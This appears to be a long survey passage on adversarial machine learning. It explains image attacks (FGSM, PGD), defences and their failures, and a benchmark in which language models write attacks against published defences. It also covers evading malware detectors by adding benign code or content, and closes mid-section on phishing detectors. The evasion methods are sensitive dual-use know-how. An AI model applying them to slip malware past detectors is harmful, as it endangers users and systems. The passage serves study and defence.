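For a 32 by 32 colour image, n is 3,072. With m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by (8/255) × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the score is a log-odds, as in the spam filter, a drop of this size reduces a 90% probability to about 7%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, as Fawzi and colleagues' result implies, and would typically move the score by only about 0.09 if all the weights were equally large.

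A neural network has no single list of weights, but the gradient of its loss L shows how each pixel value affects the loss near the current image. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The attack needs only one gradient, which the network's training software can compute almost as quickly as a prediction.

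Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can easily see such a change but can still read the digits. A linear classifier that confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time misclassified 99% of the altered images. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A much smaller change, with ε = 0.007, was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. This value corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

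### Projected gradient descent

The one-step method assumes that the gradient at the original image remains a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It works as follows:

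1. Choose a random starting image in which every pixel value is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Keep it within the range of valid brightness values too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

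In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection in step 4. Take a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It may range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. Changes elsewhere in the image may then reverse the sign of this pixel's gradient, and the value goes down to 106. The one-step attack would have gone straight to 108 and stopped.

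The 2013 attack on digits also followed a gradient and projected the result back into the allowed range of changes, measured with the ℓ1 norm. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that this method is reliable by running it from 100,000 random starting points for several images. The runs produced many different altered images with nearly the same final loss, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. These results do not rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

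### Are networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among normal images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Designers favour nearly linear networks because they are easier to train, and the one-step calculation works on any nearly linear network.

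If models are nearly linear, errors should fill broad regions of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the sign of its gradient and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Near-linearity could also explain transferability, because models trained for the same task would learn similar weights. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When a strongly nonlinear model and the network both misclassified such an image, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

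*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the input space into a vast number of small regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its one-step adversarial example would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction.

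This result refutes the strict version of the theory but not a looser one. A slope can change many times along a path and still lead upwards, and the one-step attack's frequent success would be hard to explain otherwise. Mądry and colleagues found that the one-step attack often came close to PGD's result when the budget was small. With larger budgets, some successful changes pointed partly against the original gradient.

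A large number of pixels does not by itself make a linear model vulnerable. If a photograph has four times as many pixels, the model can produce the same score with weights a quarter as large, and εmn stays the same. Its vulnerability must also depend on which patterns it has learned.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not notice. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

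E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not, and an attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. They gave each training image a random target class, altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that people would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the slight changes must have contained real information about the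 target classes.

In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to match them with the wrong labels and done worse than guessing on normal photographs, but this one classified 43.7% of them correctly. This is strong evidence that these predictive patterns exist and that networks learn them. The patterns also explain transferability, because different networks trained on similar images would learn the same ones. Transferred attacks also fooled network designs more often if they had learned more from the altered images.

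Some adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. An attack that changes a pattern in the data should affect the other networks too. But when attacks could change an image only very slightly, many of the successful ones hardly affected the other networks. Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs".

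Adversarial examples designed not to transfer are also more fragile than ordinary ones. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and most returned to the correct label. When larger changes were allowed, attacks mainly exploited shared patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on it made a network somewhat resistant to attack, which suggested that removing non-robust features might solve much of the problem. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this at ε = 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. Separating robust from non-robust features may be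 difficult in principle. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust patterns are entangled with features that people recognise.

### Too little data, or too many dimensions

Robust learning may need more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes of points that form overlapping clouds in d dimensions. They proved that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one may need a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. More data also helps in experiments. The most robust CIFAR-10 models learn from hundreds of millions of computer-generated images as well as the 50,000 original training photographs. But a shortage of data better explains why the weakness is hard to remove than why ordinary training produces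 it.

Some weakness may be unavoidable for geometric reasons. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. However the errors are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within about 4% of the sphere's radius from a misclassified input. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any sizeable part of it. Only a classifier with an extremely low error rate could keep most inputs far from its mistakes.

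Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, and experiments show that a classifier's resistance to attack depends not only on its error rate but also on where the errors lie, which training can change. In Mądry and colleagues' study, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly, so it made more than twice as many errors on normal images. Yet it resisted attack on nearly half of all images, while ordinary networks resist on almost none.

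The non-robust features explanation has the most direct evidence, because Ilyas and colleagues predicted a strange result and then obtained it. It accounts for most transferable attacks, but not for attacks that result from bugs in the model. The near-linearity of models helps explain why such transferable attacks take so little computation to find.

### Adversarial training and its costs

Ordinary training chooses parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst change within the budget:

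min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, for each small batch of images, the training program attacks every image using the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attacks change as the network does, unlike the fixed set of tricks that the adversarially trained spam filter learned from.

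With a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change reduces the score for the correct label by ε Σ |wᵢ|, which was 4.8 in the earlier example. Training can therefore lower the adversarial loss by making the weights smaller or by separating the classes more widely.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of normal digits and one-step adversarial examples, which cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the one-step attack was allowed large changes to each pixel, a network could learn to recognise the narrow set of images the attack produces, and that such networks had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). They therefore used PGD during training. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of size 2 and let each pixel change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

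The table shows how often the resulting network was correct. The last two rows show black-box attacks prepared on a surrogate.

| Attack | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| PGD on a copy with ordinary training, 7 steps | 86.0% |

The defence lowered accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Ilyas and colleagues explain that the network stops using useful but non-robust features, although they also describe data for which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robustness also requires a larger network, because the decision boundary must stay some distance from every training image and so has a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the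 same label.

Adversarial training also requires more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that using the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. The training also protects mainly against changes within the size limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network correctly classified 89.3% of digits under their strongest attack at its training limit of ε = 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded that value.

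### A guarantee from random noise

All of these figures depend on the attacks that researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the label. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues pointed out one way to obtain such a proof. They calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. A small product of these limits would guarantee that small changes have only small effects, but the product for the eight layers is about 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

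Randomised smoothing works for large networks because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.

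Suppose the classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat". If an attacker alters the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labelled "cat" cannot fall far. In the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever

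‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No attack within that radius can change the label, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

The guarantee covers the total change in the ℓ2 norm, up to a radius of 0.58. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.74, three times that radius. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers only about 2.7 brightness steps per value. More noise would extend the radius but also hide the object. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about a third of a brightness step per value, although an attacker could also put it all into a single pixel.

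The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender cannot label every possible noisy copy and has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label may still be incorrect. It also does not cover a rotated or cropped image whose pixel values have changed by more than the radius.

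### Defences that failed

Most proposed defences had no guarantee and were not tested rigorously enough. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

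Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96. Tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender who ran only PGD might report near-perfect robustness. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but usually good enough. If the defence adds random noise or random cropping, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

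Biggio and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2013 when they tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Neural networks seemed much more secure than support vector machines only because their scores were almost flat, which stopped the gradient search after a few steps. When the attack also moved the files' features towards those of legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often.

By 2020, many researchers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to run such tests. They chose the thirteen as instructive cases, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would have failed. But failures were common, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed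 defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### Stricter tests

A reader can spot some signs of a bad test without running a new attack. If an attacker may change every pixel value by more than half the brightness range, they can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier defence that had reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 of the range. A black-box attack also should not beat a white-box attack, since an attacker with full knowledge of the model could run the black-box attack too. In the table above, the white-box attacks were stronger. Adding steps to an attack should not make it less successful.

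AutoAttack (2020), a standard set of four attacks, removed much of the hand-tuning from testing defences. It includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that uses no gradients, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare defences under the same perturbation budget. A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but AutoAttack scores are only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a defence may still fail against an adaptive attack designed for it.

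### How far CIFAR-10 has come

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made an important advance by training a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 45.8% accurate on attacked images when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 (ε = 8/255). In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same ε, beating the previous record of 71.07%. Their classifier was 93.68% accurate on normal images. They trained a very large network on 500 million samples, with about seven generated images for every original CIFAR-10 image.

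They also studied how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets that differed in size and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. The other constants come from the fit. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. The study puts human accuracy at about the same level, and matching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. These are long extrapolations for one family of networks, and a better training method could change them.

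The limit of 90% seems low, since the altered images should still show what they originally showed. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, tried to classify them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points worse than on the unaltered versions.

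The study counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of a different animal or vehicle.

This undermines the usual reason for a norm limit, that a small change leaves the correct label intact. On images this small, 8 brightness steps can sometimes change what a person sees, especially when the attack targets a robust network, because such a network uses features closer to those people use. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. It still fails on 1,902 images that people can recognise, or 19% of the test set, so the faulty test explains only part of the gap. The human estimate is rough,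 since it comes from three people and assumes they would have classified all the other altered images correctly.

### Language models as attackers

Breaking a defence has usually required an expert to read its code, find out why the standard attack failed and write a better one. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language models can do this unaided. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with public code and managed to run 51 implementations. They added 24 similar defences, written in clean, simple code, from a self-study course. A model receives the code and 1,000 images and must write a program that alters the images within the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

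The models had to run the defended classifier, obtain a usable gradient from it, carry out the one-step attack and then extend it to PGD. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but at most 9 of the 51 research defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13, or 54%) but more research defences (11, or about 21%).

Much of the difficulty was with the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. It carried out the one-step attack on 13 and PGD on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving a model a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

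A successful attack in this test does not prove that a defence is worthless, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues may have run the defence with poor settings. The low success rates are also weak evidence of what later models can do, because they date from early 2025, when models were improving quickly at the kind of programming that held them back. On one test of software repairs, the best score had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. The attacks were already cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

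## Malware detectors: changes that must keep a program working

Programs break more easily than images. One wrong byte can stop a program from starting, and malware (malicious software) that doesn't run is useless to its author. This limits attacks on malware detectors, because a change in feature space is useful only if a working program in problem space can produce the altered features.

### From a program to a row of numbers

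Antivirus products usually check a program in stages. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical order. The product first looks for signatures (byte patterns from known malware), which takes hundredths of a second. A learned model then classifies the file without running it, which is called static analysis. If the result is uncertain, the product runs the program in an isolated environment for several seconds, and a second model examines its behaviour. Attacks on the static model are the best studied.

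Many static detectors for Android apps use DREBIN, a 2014 method that turns an app into a set of text strings. Some strings come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Others come from the code, such as network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. The app is then represented as a long row of numbers, with one position for each string in the training data. A position holds a 1 if the app contains that string and a 0 if not. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used rows of 1,461,078 positions. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) found a median of 199 strings per app in a different collection, so almost every position is 0.

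Windows detectors use similar information, such as the functions a program imports, the layout of its file and statistics about its bytes. Some instead feed the raw bytes into a neural network.

The row of numbers omits most of what a program does, including which parts of the code call which others. An app can therefore gain strings without behaving differently, which gives attackers some freedom to change it. But many altered rows do not match any working program. If a malicious app makes money by sending text messages, its author cannot just change the position for sending messages from 1 to 0. The author also cannot always change one position alone, because code that calls one function often needs others.

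### Four conditions and their side effects

Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions for a real change to a program. The first concerns which transformations are available. An attacker may add, remove or rewrite parts of a program, but most studies allow only additions, because removing something may break the malware.

The second condition is that the altered program must behave as the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers run the same tests on both or design the added code so that it never runs. The third condition is plausibility. To meet it, Pierazzi and colleagues used code from real apps in their experiment. Each piece could add at most one new permission, and it could not be one that Android's documentation classes as dangerous.

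Finally, the change must survive preprocessing. Before computing any features, a defender can strip out code that never runs or ignore permissions that the app never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier attack, which only added entries to the manifest, would fail against such preprocessing.

Meeting these conditions often changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. If T is the alteration made to program z, whose original features are x, then

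φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here φ is the feature mapping, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η stands for the side-effect features.

Suppose a detector adds up points for an app's features and flags any app that scores 2 or more. A malicious app scores 2.6. A calendar screen subtracts 1.0, so a search in feature space finds that adding one would lower the score to 1.6. But a working calendar screen needs permission to read the calendar, and this side effect adds 0.7. The real app therefore scores 2.3 and is still flagged. If the malware had already requested the permission, those 0.7 points would already be part of its 2.6, so adding the screen would lower the score to 1.6 and the app would pass. The same added code can therefore disguise one program but not another. Side effects can also help the attacker by lowering the score further.

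Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if one exists in feature space. A defender who can rule out every feature-space attack is therefore safe from real ones. A feature-space attack does not guarantee a real one unless the attacker can set every feature at will, as with the pixels of an image.

### What happened to detection rates

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The detectors were a linear model on DREBIN features and a hardened version with more evenly spread weights, which forces an attacker to change more features. Before the attack, the first model caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and the hardened one caught 4,108 (69%). The attacker, who had full knowledge of the models, added pieces of code from benign apps to the malware they had caught. Whenever the software making these changes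 didn't crash, the altered app evaded detection. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

The hardened model forced the attacker to change more features, but this made little practical difference because one piece of real code adds many features at once. Counting changed features had therefore exaggerated the defence's strength.

A competition at a 2025 machine-learning security conference compared newer detectors under stricter rules. The detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. The rules allowed false alarms on at most 1% of the benign apps. The table, from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues' results, shows the percentage of malicious apps caught.

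| Detector | False positives | Unaltered | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (two neural networks) | 0.98% | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Linear, weights spread evenly | 0.44% | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT (neural network) | 0.40% | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Linear, original DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

In the columns for changed features, the attacker edited the rows of numbers directly, saw the detector's confidence scores and could make unlimited queries. In the last column, the attacker had to produce altered apps, changing at most 100 features, without knowing the model or its features. Most detectors did better in this test than against 100 direct changes, both because the attacker knew less and because real apps are harder to alter.

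DeepTrust combines two networks of the same design, one with strong adversarial training and one with weak. If the strong network classifies an app as malicious with high confidence, DeepTrust uses that result. Otherwise it may use the weak network's result, and it returns to the strong network's for the remaining cases. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this confuses an attacker who sees only the final score and cannot tell which network produced it. DeepTrust's performance barely dropped when the attacker altered real apps, but an adaptive attacker who knew its design might do better.

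The strong network alone caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, more than the combination did, but it also flagged 1.7% of benign apps and would have been disqualified for exceeding the limit on false positives.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors of Windows malware on the same set of about 600,000 programs. They set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%, except for certified detectors, whose guarantees depend on a fixed majority vote. They then altered malware by overwriting parts of the file that Windows does not need or by adding up to several megabytes of content.

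The next table gives two scores from 0 to 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct, so it is high only if both are high. The robustness score averages the detection rate over changes of different sizes.

| Detector | F1 on unaltered programs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on hand-designed features | 99 | 80 |
| Network reading the first 100 KB | 97 | 79 |
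| The same network, voting over fixed-size chunks | 96 | 58 |
| Network reading the first 2 MB | 99 | 18 |
| Image classifier, with the program drawn as a picture | 97 | 1 |

All five detectors were highly accurate on unaltered programs, so ordinary accuracy did not show which would withstand an attack. The second detector may have been robust partly because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and much of the added content lay beyond that point. An attack that placed its changes within the first 100 KB could be more successful.

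The chunk-voting detector is a certified defence, related to the randomised smoothing used for images. It classifies each chunk separately and takes the majority label, which guarantees that an attacker who can alter only a few chunks cannot change the result. The guarantee does not cover large additions. If 7 of a program's 10 chunks look malicious and an attacker adds 8 benign ones, only 7 of 18 look malicious and the program passes. The certified detectors might do even worse than the table suggests, because they were tested only on adversarial examples made for other models. Attacking them directly took too much computing power.

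### A commercial antivirus product in 2019

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could mislead CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product with a learned model, by adding benign content to malicious files without changing the malicious code. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) attributes the weakness to the model's heavy reliance on particular strings. It gives the reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in the vendor's own tests, and says that an attacker would need little effort in either case. SecurityWeek reported the researchers' figure as over 83% of 384 malicious files, and said that they published before the vendor could release a patch but withheld some details.

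BlackBerry Cylance (2019), the vendor, replied that this "was not a universal bypass" and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It made three changes:

- The software that computes the features now checks for tampering.
- The model detects when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
- The features that were easiest to manipulate are gone.

The vendor considered the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the reported strings from working and to make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to evade detection. It advised customers to keep other layers of protection, such as checks on network traffic and email.

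Fooling one component need not defeat a whole product, as the vendor said, but the components are not independent if one determines which files the next will examine. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open system with signatures, a static model and a behavioural model. To save time, the system sends the behavioural model only the programs that the static model can't classify confidently. If the static model gives a program a very low probability of being malicious, the system accepts it without running it. They found that skipping this check made the system easier to attack, and that attackers who knew more about its components evaded it more often.

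### Scores that cannot fall

The 2019 attack worked because benign content could lower a malicious file's score. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, had started from the principle that adding functions to malware should not make it look benign. A classifier follows this principle if it is monotone, meaning that

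f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S)

for any program with features S and any added features A. The simplest way to achieve this is to forbid negative weights. An attacker can then lower the score only by removing malicious features, as *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out.

A hypothetical linear malware detector scores apps on three features and has a threshold of 2. It gives an app 2 points for sending text messages, 1 point for starting when the phone is switched on, and −1.5 points for having a calendar screen. A malicious app that sends costly text messages and starts with the phone scores 3, so the detector flags it. If the app's author adds a calendar screen, the score falls to 1.5 and the app passes.

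A monotone version of the model cannot give the calendar a negative weight, so it sets the weight to 0. The malware scores 3 with or without the calendar, so the detector flags it either way. But the detector also flags a legitimate reminder app that texts clients about appointments, starts when the phone does and has a calendar. The ordinary model would have accepted this app with a score of 1.5. Raising the threshold above 3 would let the reminder app through, but it would also let the malware through.

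The reminder app and the disguised malware have the same three features, so no detector that uses only these features can tell them apart. The ordinary model accepts both, while the monotone model blocks both. The monotone model loses accuracy because it also cannot tell the reminder app from the undisguised malware, which the ordinary model can do.

Other kinds of robust detector cannot avoid this drawback. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) characterises every certifiably robust detector as a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function. For additions, this is because a detector that must keep flagging a malicious program whatever anyone adds to it can only change a label from benign to malicious as content grows.

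A defender can still reduce this downside by choosing better features and a better way to combine them. Herzog and colleagues tested this on 224,965 apps from the Google Play store. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. In the attacks, the attacker could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app.

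| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker with full knowledge evaded the ordinary versions in the table at least 96% of the time. The attacker never evaded the monotone versions, as is mathematically guaranteed.

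All these F1 scores are low. A detector would score 38, for example, if it caught 38% of malware and 38% of its alarms were correct. The Windows detectors scored in the high 90s partly because their test programs came from the same period as their training data. Here the test apps were up to three years newer than the original training data, and 85% of the distinct strings in them did not appear in the training year.

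Herzog and colleagues' monotone detector, MalSets, handles new strings with a general text encoder, which turns any string into numbers that reflect its content. A small network then reduces these to 200 values per string. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value found in the app, then adds up these maxima using weights that cannot be negative. A new string can raise a maximum but never lower it. Keeping only the maximum also prevents many slightly suspicious strings in a large, harmless app from adding up to a high score.

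The maximum alone gives little protection. When the final weights could be negative, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded 96.5% of the time, because benign additions raised the values that counted towards a benign label.

Reading every string also reduces confusion like that between the reminder app and the malware. With a fixed list of 10,000 strings, every visible feature of 32% of malicious apps also appeared in some benign app. With all strings, the figure fell to 3%.

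MalSets still has an F1 score about a fifth lower than its ordinary counterpart's, so whether it is worth using depends on how often attackers adapt. In a further test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the monthly retraining included the altered apps. The ordinary version learned to catch many of them, but its F1 score fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 against a more persistent attacker. MalSets stayed at 38.4. An operator who faces few such attacks would catch more malware with the ordinary version.

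The guarantee covers only added features. In the three-feature example, a malware author who hid the message-sending code from the feature extractor would lower the score from 3 to 1 and evade detection. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obscure features, but they did not test such changes.

### Looking for suspicious sequences of queries

Some attackers submit a program, alter it in response to the result and submit it again, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with test emails. A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and looks for such sequences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, which compares each new query with the stored ones and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. Some stateful defences have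 cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

Rashid and Such (2023) found in *MalProtect* that similarity checks from other fields worked much less well for malware. This may be because a single change to a program can add many features at once. Suppose an app has 200 features. If the attacker adds 3, the two versions share 200 of 203 features, or 99%, and look suspiciously alike. But a single piece of benign code might add 60 features, which lowers the overlap to 200 of 260, or 77%. A threshold low enough to catch that version would also catch many honest developers' updates, such as minor corrections, which closely resemble earlier releases.

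The defence MalProtect combines several signs of an attack. It checks the distance between queries, which features recur across them, and how many features each query contains. It also checks the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, because this error is larger for unusual programs. Another model weighs these signs to predict whether an attack is under way. MalProtect pools the queries of all users, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

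Rashid and Such report that their defence, MalProtect, reduced the success of query attacks by more than 80% on both Android and Windows malware. Even an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of the defence had little success. The tests were in feature space, where attackers have more freedom than with real programs, which makes the result more convincing. But Rashid and Such designed the adaptive attack themselves, and many image defences that passed their designers' own tests failed when other researchers attacked them.

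A stateful defence also works only if it receives the attacker's queries. An attacker who prepares a program on a surrogate model may send the real detector only the finished version. Antivirus vendors often install signatures and learned models on customers' computers. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to extract them there. An attacker who does so can test any number of versions without querying the vendor.

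## Phishing detectors: what real attackers do

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or email provider to collect visitors' passwords and card details. In most experiments on images and malware, researchers made the altered inputs themselves. But criminals produce phishing pages in large numbers and security companies collect them, so phishing is an unusually good area for comparing real attackers with those described in research papers.

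### Address, code and appearance

A detector can judge a page by its address, its code or its appearance on the screen. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a filter that Google built and that ran inside the Chrome and Firefox browsers. It read the parts of the address, the domains to which the page's links and forms led, and the words in the text. From these it computed 995 features, combined them into 2,130 rules and calculated a score:

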